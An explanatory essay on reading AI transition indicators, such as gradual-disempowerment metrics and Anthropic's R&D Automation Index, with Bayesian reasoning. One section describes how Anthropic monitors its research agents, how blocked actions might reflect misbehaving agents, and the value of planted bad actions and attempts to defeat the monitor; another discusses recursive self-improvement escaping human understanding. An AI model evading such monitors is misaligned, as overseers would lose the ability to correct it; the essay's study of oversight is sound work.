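# Reading AI transition indicators as signs of progress or danger

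## Why one AI indicator can support opposite verdicts

An AI transition indicator is a quantity that people track over time because they think it bears on how the spread of artificial intelligence is going. Examples include the share of firms that use AI and the share of new software that AI writes. A *reading* is an indicator's value or trend at a given time, before anyone judges it. A *verdict* is the claim that the reading shows the transition going well or badly. In public discussion of AI, people often move from reading to verdict in a single sentence, although the same reading can usually support either verdict.

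If everyone used AI to write all of their code, an indicator of AI-written code would stand at 100%. David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, points out in *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* that these people would not necessarily have lost power in any important sense. Many observers would welcome the change, because AI would be doing so much valuable work for them. Disempowerment, in the broad sense, is the loss of people's ability to judge, act or shape outcomes by their own values, and programmers who no longer write code themselves have not obviously lost that ability.

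Two hypothetical software teams could both report a figure of 100% and still differ in how much they depend on AI. In the first team, the engineers decide what to build, read what the AI produces, reject a good part of it and could repair the rest by hand. In the second, the engineers approve code they have not read, and would have to shut their product down if the AI became unavailable. Both teams have delegated their coding, since delegation means handing a task or decision to an AI system, with or without human review. But only the second team is dependent on AI, meaning that withdrawing it would leave people unable to do something that matters to them.

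Compilers, the programs that translate human-readable code into machine instructions, are a loose precedent. For decades they have produced nearly all the instructions that computers run, and few programmers regard this as a loss of control. But a compiler follows fixed rules, while an AI system fills in choices that its user left open, so how far the precedent applies is part of the dispute.

Krueger's complaint goes beyond software. He writes that many proposals for measuring disempowerment do not separate uses of AI that empower people from uses that disempower them, and he finds it hard in general to name adoption metrics (counts of how much people use AI) that clearly track disempowerment. He would add other evidence, such as interviews with people who use AI in a given trade, and he sketches a few tests that are more direct. He shares the worry about disempowerment, and co-wrote one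 of the papers that made people want such measurements.

### The metrics in *Gradual Disempowerment*

That paper argues that people could lose control of their societies without any AI system seizing power or disobeying its owner. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, start from the observation that economies, cultures and states depend on human participation, and that this dependence has helped to keep them working for people. As AI replaces human labour and thinking, the need for people shrinks. Explicit controls such as voting and consumer choice then weaken, and so does the quieter pressure that people exert by being indispensable. Kulveit and colleagues want to detect this early, and they propose metrics for three areas of society:

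- **Economic:** labour's share of GDP (roughly, the part of national income that goes to workers), the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make, the amount that AI systems spend without supervision, and the division of wealth between AI-heavy and human-centred industries.
- **Cultural:** the proportion of widely consumed content that AI mainly creates, the prevalence and depth of relationships between people and AI, and changes in the way culture is passed on.
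- **Political:** the complexity of legislation, as a proxy for whether people can still understand it, the role of AI in legal processes, policy formation and propaganda, and the power of traditional democratic mechanisms to influence outcomes.

Most of these metrics measure how much AI is present. Only a few, such as the power of democratic mechanisms, come close to measuring human influence itself, and those are the hardest to quantify. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge the deeper problem that researchers lack "external reference points" for judging how well many of these systems still serve people. For example, nobody has an instrument for checking a culture the way an engineer can check a thermostat with a thermometer.

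If labour's share of GDP fell for a decade, the fall could have a benign interpretation like the one the AI researcher Matthew Barnett supplied in an April 2024 comment on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*. He objected that the paper's definition of "disempowerment" was vague enough to cover a world in which people receive less than 1% of world income but still have a high absolute standard of living. For example, if total income grew a thousandfold while people's share fell to 1%, people would together receive ten times what the world earns today. They might receive this income as owners of capital, with labour's share close to zero.

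David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and another co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, gives the alarming interpretation in an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in August 2025. He describes a small population that legally owns an enormous machine economy but produces nothing in it and doesn't decide what happens there. He doubts that its property rights would hold in practice. He concedes that he has no decisive argument for this and that people might go on collecting a small rent forever, but he worries about how exposed they would be. Kulveit and colleagues likewise warn that prosperity can mask a loss of influence, in which case income statistics would look healthy while that influence declined.

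A rise in the AI-made share of films, songs and articles is just as hard to judge. It may mean that people who could never afford a studio can now make what they had in mind, or that speakers of small languages now have television for their children. Kulveit and colleagues concede that culture made by AI is "not obviously bad". But culture also shapes what people want and admire. Duvenaud expects AI systems to increasingly pass ideas to one another, until humans have no influence on the process and the ideas that spread best among machines prevail.

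One person can interpret the same indicator both ways, as Duvenaud does with AI's role in policy formation. He expects politicians to lean on chatbots until the politicians become something like "passthroughs" for the chatbots. He thinks this is not necessarily bad in the short run, since good politicians already rely heavily on human advisers. He also thinks AI advisers could make parties and parliaments work better, so that voters feel better represented. Over a longer period, he expects competition to force any governing party to disempower the population, whatever it promised about keeping humans in charge. If a survey next year found that most legislators consult AI every day, the result would fit his short-run and long-run views equally well.

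Kulveit and colleagues recognise that their metrics need interpretation. Their research priorities include distinguishing beneficial augmentation of human capabilities from harmful displacement of human influence, finding the thresholds past which influence is critically weakened, and measuring which interventions work. They proposed the metrics before there was a method for judging them, and that method is still missing. In May 2025 Douglas, in *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects*, still listed as open questions which features of the world are relevant indicators, how to build a representative set of them, and how to allow for things that are important but hard to measure. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in the RAND study *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, found no widely accepted metrics for the erosion of human decision-making and proposed some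 of their own. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises the question of augmentation or displacement for armed forces and calls for a formal framework that would clearly define gradual disempowerment. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) is a later attempt to tell augmentation from displacement in single conversations with a chatbot.

### A dashboard that starts from the verdict

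Dashboards let people follow many indicators at once. *From glitter to gold* (Rossi, Adams and colleagues, 2025) defines them as tools that compile and summarize key performance data. In a hospital, "performance" is easy to interpret because everyone agrees that infections should go down, but people don't agree on whether the share of code that AI writes should go up or down. A designer therefore can't determine from the data whether the arrow beside that figure should be green or red.

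The website *Tracking AI Influence* gathers metrics of AI's influence over economic, cultural and social systems. Before seeing the charts, visitors read an introduction warning that AI systems, as they take over human roles in work, creativity, governance and companionship, "may gradually erode the mechanisms that keep our societies aligned with human interests". It adds that, left unchecked, the shift could produce societies that function efficiently but "no longer for human ends". The links for further reading cover the same danger. This framing leads visitors to read a rising line as a sign of danger. If a trade ministry put the same charts under an introduction about productivity, its visitors would read the same lines as signs of success.

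The site's makers are open about their concern and hedge it with "may" and "could", but they have also taken a side in an ongoing dispute. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, for treating technical progress as uninterrupted and leaving out how a society shapes a technology as it adopts it. If that criticism is right, a rise in AI use does not by itself point towards the end state described in the site's introduction. A visitor who doubts the theory needs another way to judge the charts.

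### The steps from a reading to a verdict

Such a route has five steps, each using the answer to the one before. The example below applies them to a company that reports that AI wrote 60% of its new code this year (an illustrative figure).

1. **What is counted.** "Written by AI" might cover every line that a programmer accepted from a suggestion, or only programs that no human edited. The same company could report very different percentages under these definitions, with no change in how anyone works.
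2. **The baseline.** A baseline is the level or trend with which someone compares a reading. Against 30% last year, 60% is a steep rise. Against 80% at rival firms it is low, and an observer who feared rapid change might even find it reassuring.
3. **The counterfactual.** This is what would have happened without the AI use in question. Perhaps the company's engineers would have written the same programs by hand, in which case AI displaced their work. Perhaps nobody would have written the programs at all, because they were not worth an engineer's time, and then AI added something and displaced nobody.
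4. **The value standard.** A value standard is a stated account of what makes a transition good. If the standard is welfare, cheap software that works counts in favour. If it is human influence over decisions, the observer has to ask who chose what the software does, and cheapness is beside the point.
5. **Reversibility.** This is the practical ability to return to an earlier arrangement, measured by cost, time and performance. A company that could go back to hand-written code within a month has made a different kind of change from one whose last capable engineers have retired.

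Reversibility comes last because it determines how serious a bad verdict is. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) includes it in the definition of the worst case, permanent disempowerment, which requires that people both lose meaningful influence and permanently lack any realistic means of restoring it. The paper also warns that dependence does not necessarily produce disempowerment. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making if they had to.

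Someone who goes straight from "60%" to "alarming" has assumed an answer at each of these steps. The assumption about the counterfactual usually affects the verdict most, because people naturally picture a human who would otherwise have done the task.

### Ambiguity about facts and ambiguity about values

More data would remove some of the uncertainty in a reading. It could answer factual questions such as whether engineers read the code they approve and whether they could repair it without AI. The answers may be hard to get, but researchers know what they would look like. A reading is *factually ambiguous* when its direction depends on questions like these.

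Other uncertainty would remain no matter how much data we had. A reading is *normatively ambiguous* when people who accept all the same facts would reach different verdicts because they hold different value standards. For example, one reader replied to Krueger's post by asking whether the people in Iain Banks's Culture novels, who have no actual power over their civilisation's superintelligent machines, called Minds, are empowered, pets, or both. Banks's readers have all the evidence there is and can still disagree. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* acknowledges that assessing lost influence, its own subject, involves judgments about which forms of influence matter and whose interests count. Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, treats the meaning of "human disempowerment" as a question that comes before the empirical ones and that philosophers are better placed to answer.

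A rough way to sort a disagreement is to imagine giving both sides every measurement they ask for and see what they still argue about. Real disputes tend to include some disagreements that the measurements would settle and some that would remain. Duvenaud and Barnett, for instance, both compare what AI may do to humanity with the decline of the aristocracy, but they draw opposite lessons. Duvenaud treats it as a warning, because the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections, yet a vast new source of wealth grew up around it and mostly passed it by. Barnett, replying in January 2025 to Kulveit's forum post about the paper, used the same history to argue that gradual and peaceful disempowerment could be good from an impartial point of view, because most people do not regard the aristocracy's loss of influence as a misfortune.

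Duvenaud believes the aristocrats ended up a little poorer in absolute terms, while Barnett holds that their well-being did not necessarily decline. A historian with estate records could make progress on that historical question, but the records would not settle whether a group's loss of power is bad when the group stays comfortable and others gain. Duvenaud thinks existing humans, or something like them, should decide roughly what happens to the future, so that competition does not produce an outcome nobody endorses. Barnett's impartial standard gives equal weight to the interests of every being that can have them, and someone who accepts it may find Duvenaud's view partial to humans.

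The same division applies to Krueger's opening example of programmers. A good survey could show how many of them read the AI's code and how many could work without AI, which would answer much of what the 100% figure leaves open. It would not settle whether an engineer has lost anything if she can still write code but no longer wants to and is happier not doing it. That depends on whether we judge only how well her life goes or also how much of it she decides.

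## What figures on delegation and AI output count

A percentage of work done by AI depends on how people define a unit of work and judge how much of it the AI did. The R&D Automation Index, published on 17 September 2026 in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, involves several such decisions. The index is Anthropic's estimate of how much of its own AI research and development is carried out by Claude, the AI models it develops. By this estimate, Claude "leads" 26% of the work as of August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

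### How Anthropic arrived at 26%

Anthropic began with records of its own work, which according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* included workplace chats on Slack and other internal documents. It sampled tasks from these records and sorted them into a tree, in which broad kinds of work branch into narrower ones. Claude then rated how much of each task AI does, and Anthropic combined the ratings into percentages for its AI R&D as a whole.

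The ratings use a scale from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends. The scale runs from AL0, where AI has no part in a task, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, "collaborates", AI can do large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, "leads", it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. An AL5 system would find a problem, decide what to do about it, and build, test and deploy a solution. Anthropic put more than 90% of its AI R&D at "collaborates" or above in August and none of it at AL5. At least 64% was therefore at "collaborates" itself, so close human direction is the normal case.

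Different choices about how to measure the same work could have produced a different percentage. Written records probably capture a bug fix better than a conversation over lunch about which model to train next. The percentage also depends on how tasks are weighted. Suppose a laboratory completes 90 small fixes, all led by AI, and ten experiments, all led by people. AI then leads 90% of the tasks, but if each fix takes one hour and each experiment takes 90, it leads only about 9% of the hours.

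Claude was also judging work it had helped to do. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges this risk of bias and the lack of a standard method across companies. Park (2026), in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, a detailed Korean account of the post, says an outside check would need a shared method and a test of the judging model by a third party or by another company's model. A biased judge would distort the level more than the trend if the same judge rated both months in the same way. A modest bias could hardly explain all of the jump from under 1% to 26%.

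A subtler problem is that AI changes which tasks exist. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, raised this objection to any "fraction of work done by AIs". If a company's staff complete 100 tasks a month without AI, and the company then uses AI for 35 extra tasks that nobody had thought worth doing, AI leads 35 of 135 tasks, or 26%, while the staff do exactly what they did before. This example is hypothetical, and Anthropic's staff have clearly changed how they work, but it shows that AI's share can rise without AI taking over any existing task.

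Yeni Şafak's *Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic AI research* also goes further than the word "leads" by describing Claude as "directing" more than a quarter of the company's research and development. At AL4, a person gives the instruction and supervises the work, so "directing" describes the person's role better than Claude's.

### Productivity, or research that people cannot follow

Many people would be pleased to see a research organisation hand a quarter of its work to a capable assistant. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, treats the figure as the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. According to Park, Anthropic argues that automation lets laboratories in democratic countries build better models faster while spending more time on safety checks and testing before release.

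There is some evidence for the productivity part. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that the company was producing more code per person, closing more sales per representative and processing more contracts as AI agents spread. (An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions by itself, such as editing files and running tests.) The researchers also followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. This makes it less likely that output rose simply because the company hired more productive people, though employees may have adopted the tools just when they had more to do.

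The alarming interpretation also comes from Anthropic. Its post begins by observing that AI systems "have begun to automate more of the process of building themselves". According to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026), the company warns that faster development could make models harder for humans to understand and control. The worry is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable successors with less and less human help. If people understand each generation less well than the one before, they might lose the ability to correct the process even while they are formally in charge of it.

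Wilmers and colleagues report that by August, interactive AI agents were working six times as many hours as employees. Even non-technical staff would need half the working week to read everything their agents produced. They write that the acceleration "makes human attention the bottleneck for agent output". Employees have responded with what the researchers call "meta-work", which means building tools to see what the agents are doing and monitoring the flow of their work.

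A manager can stay in control of a large department without reading every document it produces, because she can usually rely on subordinates who understand the parts she skips. If those subordinates are AI agents, it is less clear who understands the work. A task rated "leads" has a human supervisor by definition, but the rating doesn't measure how good the supervision is, so the 26% figure could come from attentive managers or overwhelmed ones.

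The optimistic case also requires the time saved to go into safety. Anthropic reported that in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, safety work received about 6% of the computing power it used for AI R&D, and about 12% of the portion used for AI-driven AI R&D. Business Today notes that Anthropic regards these as conservative estimates, and that some safety research needs human expertise more than computing power. Figures for a single week also cannot show whether safety's share is rising as Claude takes on more of the work.

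Outside access has not removed the ambiguity. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep confidential information from other developers, though METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations". Researchers at both organisations saw far more than one headline percentage, but they remained significantly uncertain and could not easily agree on what the evidence meant.

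### What the oversight figures add

Along with the index, Anthropic published figures on how it monitors its agents. In August, about 30,000 agents at a time were doing research and engineering on its most-used internal platform. An online monitor checked every action before it took effect, usually within seconds. Of more than a billion decisions that month, the monitor blocked about one in 47,000, or somewhat more than 21,000.

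An offline monitor examines activity afterwards. Mint reports that the monitor flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and that about 50 of the highest-priority cases go to humans, or about one flagged transcript in 2,000. Employees also look at some of the work they get back from agents, but these figures do not include that.

These numbers bear on whether anything checks an agent's decision before it takes effect, which the index does not measure. Full monitoring coverage is reassuring in one respect, because an agent on the platform cannot act unmonitored.

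The low blocking rate is harder to interpret. It would be the same whether agents attempted something harmful once in 47,000 decisions and the monitor caught every attempt, or they attempted it ten times as often and the monitor caught a tenth of the attempts. Some blocked actions may also have been harmless. To tell these cases apart, Anthropic would have to plant known bad actions and publish the proportion that the monitor catches. Park's list of requirements for outside verification includes this detection rate and independent attempts to defeat the monitor.

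Even a perfect monitor would address only part of the concern about control, because it looks only for agents that misbehave. An agent could obey every rule and still produce a training method that works for reasons no employee understands, and the monitor would not block it.

### Automation and augmentation in the Economic Index

Anthropic also collects figures on delegation among its customers through its Economic Index, which sorts samples of Claude conversations by how the user and Claude divide the work. The Decoder, a technology news site, explains the two main categories. In *augmentation*, users work with Claude by iterating on a task, having a concept explained or asking for feedback. In *automation*, they hand over a task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth.

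Poleg's *AI at Work* notes, in the method for its chart of the automation share, that automation has two subcategories. In a "directive" conversation, the user gives an instruction and takes the result. In a "feedback loop", the user mainly reports what happened, for example by pasting in an error message so that Claude can fix its own code.

In September 2025 Anthropic classed about half of the conversations on Claude.ai, its chat service, as automation. The share was 77% for businesses that used the API, the interface through which a company's own software sends requests to Claude. In its January 2026 report, which covered usage from November 2025, Anthropic found that augmentation made up just over half of Claude.ai conversations, while automation still dominated API traffic. The difference is partly due to the design of the two products. When a program sends 10,000 invoices to Claude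 overnight, no one is there to discuss them, and the people who built the program decided earlier what to automate.

For the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) measured delegation more finely, rating how much Claude was left to decide for itself from 1 ("none") to 5 ("extreme"). The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programming with agents, than in chat and Cowork, its product for other agentic work. About two thirds of that gap came from people delegating more when doing the same kind of task. For example, the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced a blog post contained a single human prompt.

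By this measure, Claude has very little to decide when it translates or calculates, because the text or the sum largely determines the answer. Yet someone who pastes in a letter and asks for it in French has delegated the whole task, so the conversation would normally be classified as automation. The automation label therefore describes the form of the exchange and can apply even when the AI has almost no discretion.

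Delegation can also be a sign of competence. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. The more expertise a person had in the subject, the more work Claude did per instruction. If heavy delegation always meant weak control, we would expect experts to delegate less.

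The opposite mistake is to treat augmentation as safe. A man might spend an evening discussing with a chatbot whether to leave his job, repeatedly ask for its opinion, and then do what it recommends. This conversation would count as augmentation because it is collaborative, but he may have given up more of his own judgment than someone who asked for a letter to be translated.

The June edition also included a survey of about 9,700 Claude users, linked to their usage records. Those who delegated most were the most optimistic about AI's effect on their pay, job security and sense of meaning, and felt their skills were becoming more valuable. This counts against the idea that heavy users generally feel pushed aside. But the sample leaves out people who avoid Claude or rarely use it, and people who expect to do well out of AI may delegate more for that reason. A person can also be sincerely optimistic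 while becoming dependent on AI.

### Activity, output and outcome

Anthropic's best-known figure on AI output is the share of its code that Claude writes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* put it at more than 80% of the code merged (accepted into the company's shared code) in May 2026. Engineers who now write only a fifth of the code would be getting five times as much done only if writing code were all they did, each line were worth as much as before, and Claude's share took none of their time.

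The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has become the constraint inside the company, and that Anthropic describes this as a case of Amdahl's law. The law comes from computing and states how much a whole process gains when one part of it speeds up. If that part takes up a fraction *p* of the original time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

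1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Suppose that writing code takes 40% of a project's time and AI makes it ten times faster. The whole project becomes 1 / (0.6 + 0.04), or about 1.6, times faster. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the project would be only about 1.67 times faster, because planning, review and testing would take as long as before. A post from Redwood Research adds that AI makes it easy to generate a lot of code of very low value. The post's guess is that engineers would become less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code.

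People often use "productivity" to mean three different things. *Activity* is the work done, such as lines of code written or hours that agents run. *Output* is what the work delivers, such as a finished program. *Outcome* is the difference the output makes to people, such as whether they use the program and are better off for it. Most figures on AI and work measure activity, because computers record it automatically. The gains that Wilmers and colleagues found at Anthropic include more code per person, which is a rise in activity, and more contracts processed, which is a rise in output.

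Suppose a software company adopts AI and its programmers write twice as much code, but the company releases only a tenth more programs and downloads don't change (illustrative figures). Someone who saw only the amount of code might conclude that AI had doubled what the programmers achieve, while the download figures would suggest that users had hardly noticed.

However, downloads are an imperfect measure of outcome. A release that fixes a security hole can help existing users without attracting new ones, and a program may take a while to gain users. Flat downloads would be a good reason not to assume that writing more code brought benefits, but they would not show that the additional code was worthless.

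Software teams can also count pull requests, which fall between activity and output. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code that other people can review before merging it. A team's pull requests might double after it adopts AI, while the proportion that colleagues merge and the proportion they later revert, or undo, stay the same. If AI were producing a lot of obviously bad code, we would expect a larger proportion to be rejected or reverted.

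If the volume of changes doubles while the merge and reversal rates stay flat, the number of merged changes doubles, and so does the number that someone later has to undo. The merge rate might also stay flat because reviewers with twice as much to read approve changes they have barely looked at. Changes are reversed only after someone notices a fault, so the reversal rate leaves out faults that no one has noticed. A merged change may also not have been released or benefited users yet.

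Better data on output and outcomes would help show whether AI makes people more productive, but not whether they keep their influence, since a company could ship excellent software that its engineers no longer understand. To judge influence, an observer needs to know what was at stake in the delegated work, whether anyone reviewed it properly, and whether people could have refused the AI's contribution. The table shows where four of the indicators above fall short.

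| Indicator | What it counts | Stakes it leaves out | Review it leaves out | Ability to refuse it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R&D Automation Index, share at "leads" | Anthropic's AI R&D in which Claude can do most of a task from a high-level prompt | Whether the task is a routine fix or shapes the next model | How closely the human supervisor checks the work | Whether staff could reject the result and do the task themselves |
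| Economic Index, automation share | Conversations or API requests in which the user hands over a task with little back-and-forth | Whether the task is a translated letter or a decision about someone's loan | What the user does with the answer afterwards | Whether the user chose to delegate or an employer required it |
| Claude's share of merged code at Anthropic | Accepted code that Claude wrote | Whether the code formats a report or controls a safety monitor | Whether a person read and understood the code before merging it | Whether engineers could maintain the product without Claude |
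| Pull requests per developer | Changes that developers propose to shared code | How much each change matters to users | How carefully colleagues read a change before accepting it | Whether a developer could work without AI and still keep up |

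## When a rising indicator is evidence

An indicator reading is evidence that the AI transition is going well only if that reading is more likely when the transition is going well than when it is going badly. This rule follows from Bayes' theorem, the formula for updating confidence in a claim given new information. A reading that a healthy transition would produce may be just as likely in an unhealthy one, in which case it doesn't support either conclusion.

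The simplest version of the theorem uses odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a claim with a probability of 75% has odds of 3 to 1, and a claim with a probability of 50% has even odds. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the reading if the transition is going well, divided by its probability if the transition is going badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) gives the rule that connects them:

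odds of "going well" after the reading = odds before the reading × likelihood ratio

A ratio above 1 raises the odds that things are going well, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. The observer has to define "well" and "badly" beforehand, using some standard of value, and assign every mixed outcome to one or the other.

### Two readings from one company

Suppose an observer thinks a software company's use of AI is equally likely to be going well or badly. (The probabilities in this example are illustrative.) She learns that the share of AI-written code has risen. She would expect a rise with probability 0.95 if things were going well, because people adopt tools that help them, and with the same probability if things were going badly, because a company under competitive pressure adopts the same tools whether or not its engineers keep up. The ratio of the two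 probabilities is 1, so she stays at even odds.

She then learns the result of a different check, in which the company plants errors in its code and counts how many the human reviewers catch. They are catching a smaller proportion than before. She gives this result a probability of 0.2 if things are going well and 0.7 if they are going badly. The ratio is 0.2 / 0.7, or about 0.29, which turns even odds into odds of 2 to 7. The probability that things are going badly is now 7/9, or about 78%.

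| Reading | Probability if going well | Probability if going badly | Likelihood ratio | Probability of "badly" afterwards, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI-written code rises | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 | 50% |
| Reviewers catch fewer planted errors | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.29 | 78% |
| Reviewers catch as many or more | 0.8 | 0.3 | 2.67 | 27% |

The evidence behind the move to 78% is weaker than it looks. The fall in detection is 3.5 times as probable if things are going badly, and *Logistic regression and other statistical tools in diagnostic biomarker studies* gives a rough medical guideline that a test result with a ratio between 2 and 5 only slightly increases the likelihood of disease. The result also depends on the starting probability, so an observer who began with a 10% probability of "badly" would end at 28% after the same reading.

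A likelihood ratio applies to a particular reading and can change if someone describes the reading more precisely. In a blood test, a barely positive result and an extremely high one call for different conclusions, so *The likelihood ratio and its graphical representation* distinguishes the ratio for a positive test from the ratio for an exact value. Similarly, "the share of AI-written code rose" may have a ratio of 1, while "the share rose by 40 percentage points in a year" might have a probability of 0.1 if things are going well and 0.3 if they are going badly. The indicator would then provide some information, but only to someone who looks at how fast the share rose.

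In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a book based on articles he wrote for CIA staff, Heuer (1999) calls evidence *diagnostic* when it affects which of several explanations is more likely. The code figure is not diagnostic in this sense. In the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer compares undiagnostic evidence to a fever, which shows a doctor that a patient is ill but does little to identify the illness. He recommends a grid with the explanations across the top and the evidence down the side. The analyst works along each row, judging how probable that item would be under each explanation. Heuer warns that analysts who do this commonly find most of the support for their favourite explanation fits the others equally well.

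### When more delegation helps and then harms

A person can also misread a trend by assuming that its effect always has the same sign. Let *d* be the share of a company's tasks that people delegate to AI, and suppose that the value of the arrangement to them is

V(*d*) = 2*d* − 1.5*d*²

The formula is illustrative. The term 2*d* stands for benefits that grow steadily with delegation, and 1.5*d*² stands for harms that start small and grow faster, as people hand over the tasks that kept them informed and practiced.

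If delegation rises from 0.4 to 0.5, V rises from 0.56 to 0.625, but if it rises from 0.8 to 0.9, V falls from 0.64 to 0.585. A chart of delegation would show the same ten-point rise in both cases. V peaks at *d* = 2/3, where its slope, 2 − 3*d*, is zero. An observer can't locate that peak from the trend in *d* alone, so even after years of rising delegation without harm, they can't infer that the next ten points will be harmless too. V is still higher at 0.9 than at 0.4, so someone who says things are "going badly" at 0.9 needs to make clear that they mean getting worse.

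The peak can also move. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) presents a model in which AI assistance improves results only when people can check the AI's work reliably enough. In this model, workers may sensibly choose to delegate and still lower the quality of what they produce. Poor checking would make the losses in the formula grow faster. If 2.5*d*² replaces 1.5*d*², the peak moves down to *d* = 0.4, and raising *d* from 0.4 to 0.5, which looked beneficial before, now lowers V from 0.4 to 0.375.

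Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, derive a curve of this general shape from assumptions about how people learn. To decide well, people in their model need general knowledge, which a community shares, and knowledge of their own circumstances. Studying a problem gives them some of both. An investor who reads about bonds to plan her retirement works out what she wants and also adds a little to what her community knows. If an AI system gives her good advice about her own case, she studies less, which is reasonable from her point of view, but the community loses her contribution.

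More accurate AI advice therefore has two effects on long-run welfare. It improves each person's decisions, though each further improvement helps less because less error is left to remove. It also reduces the stock of general knowledge, which does more harm as the stock runs down. Under the model's regularity conditions, welfare rises with accuracy up to a threshold and then falls. If people's effort responds very strongly to incentives, general knowledge collapses altogether beyond a second threshold, and the drop can be sudden.

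The same model shows how hard it would be to find the threshold from a single trend. In it, as AI becomes more accurate, human learning effort and general knowledge decline both before and after welfare peaks. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that activity on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, has fallen because people now ask AI. That decline is real and may be worrying, but under their assumptions it could occur while welfare is rising or falling. Their result is also theoretical, from a working paper, and does not show where any actual society is on the curve.

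Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026), in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, reach a similar reversal for individual workers. More AI assistance raises productivity for a worker of any given skill, but it also leads people to put in less effort, and so fewer of them become highly skilled. They compare the result to Simpson's paradox, in which every group improves while the average gets worse. Suppose that 80 of 100 workers are highly skilled and produce 10 units each, while the other 20 produce 5 each, for an average of 9. With AI, skilled workers produce 11 and unskilled workers 6, but after some years only 50 workers are highly skilled. The average is now 8.5. (These figures are illustrative.)

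Aouad and colleagues describe an experiment that supports the link between effort and skill. Developers learned a new Python library with or without AI. Those with AI were not significantly more productive and scored 17% lower on a later test of understanding, code reading and debugging. Participants who asked the AI conceptual questions or adapted its suggestions by hand kept their learning, while those who passively delegated the work did not. A count of how many developers used AI would not have distinguished these two groups.

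### Five charts of one trend

Adding indicators to a dashboard doesn't add evidence if they all rise for the same reason. Suppose a dashboard shows rises in AI-written code, pull requests, agent working hours, daily users and spending on AI. An observer thinks each rise is twice as probable if things are going badly as if they are going well, so each has a likelihood ratio of 1/2 in favor of "well". If he multiplies all five ratios, he gets 1/32, and even odds become a 97% probability of "badly". But if all five rose because the company bought one coding agent for everyone, he should count the ratio only once, which gives a probability of about 67%.

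Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the readings are independent *under each hypothesis*. If we suppose that things are going badly, learning that AI writes more code must not change the probability that agents are working longer hours, and the same must hold if we suppose that things are going well. The indicators above fail this test badly. The observer should therefore ask how probable each further reading is under each hypothesis, given everything he already knows. Once he knows that the company gave everyone an agent, longer agent hours might have a probability of 0.98 under either hypothesis. The ratio is then 1, so the chart of agent hours adds no further evidence.

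Indicators that all rise with adoption are easy to mistake for separate evidence because they come from different databases and have different units. This mistake can favour optimists, who might count rising output, speed and revenue as separate proofs of benefit. A test of whether reviewers catch planted errors is more likely to add information, since their performance could improve or decline while adoption rises. But the result still depends partly on adoption if fast adoption leaves reviewers with more to read.

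Correlated indicators can still be useful when they diverge. Agent hours and human review hours might normally rise together. If agent hours triple while review hours stay flat, the gap may be more informative about oversight than either indicator alone. The observer should estimate the probability of the whole pattern under each hypothesis.

### Explaining every reading the same way

Some observers can fit any result to their view. A pessimist might say that workers who feel optimistic about AI have become complacent, and that workers who feel anxious have noticed they are losing control. An optimist might take a low rate of blocked agent actions to mean that the agents behave well, and a high rate to mean that the monitor works. Each interpretation can be plausible on its own, but it is a mistake to count both possible results in favour of the same view.

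Probability theory rules this out, because a person's present confidence in a claim must equal the average of the confidence she would have after each possible result, weighted by how probable she thinks each result is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this among the consequences of Bayes' theorem's basic definitions. In the planted-error example, the observer at even odds sees a 45% chance that detection falls, after which she would put "badly" at 78%, and a 55% chance that it holds up, after which she would put "badly" at 27%. The weighted average is 50%, where she started. If a fall would make her more worried, the absence of a fall must make her less worried. Someone whose worry would be the same after either result learns nothing from the test.

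This does not rule out explaining a result afterwards. A pessimist who expected detection to fall can explain why it held up, perhaps because the company hired better reviewers, as long as she also becomes less confident in her view. And a view that no adoption figure could contradict might still be true. Gradual disempowerment could be under way in a society whose adoption figures match those of a flourishing one. Those figures would not be evidence of it, so anyone who believes it is happening would need other evidence.

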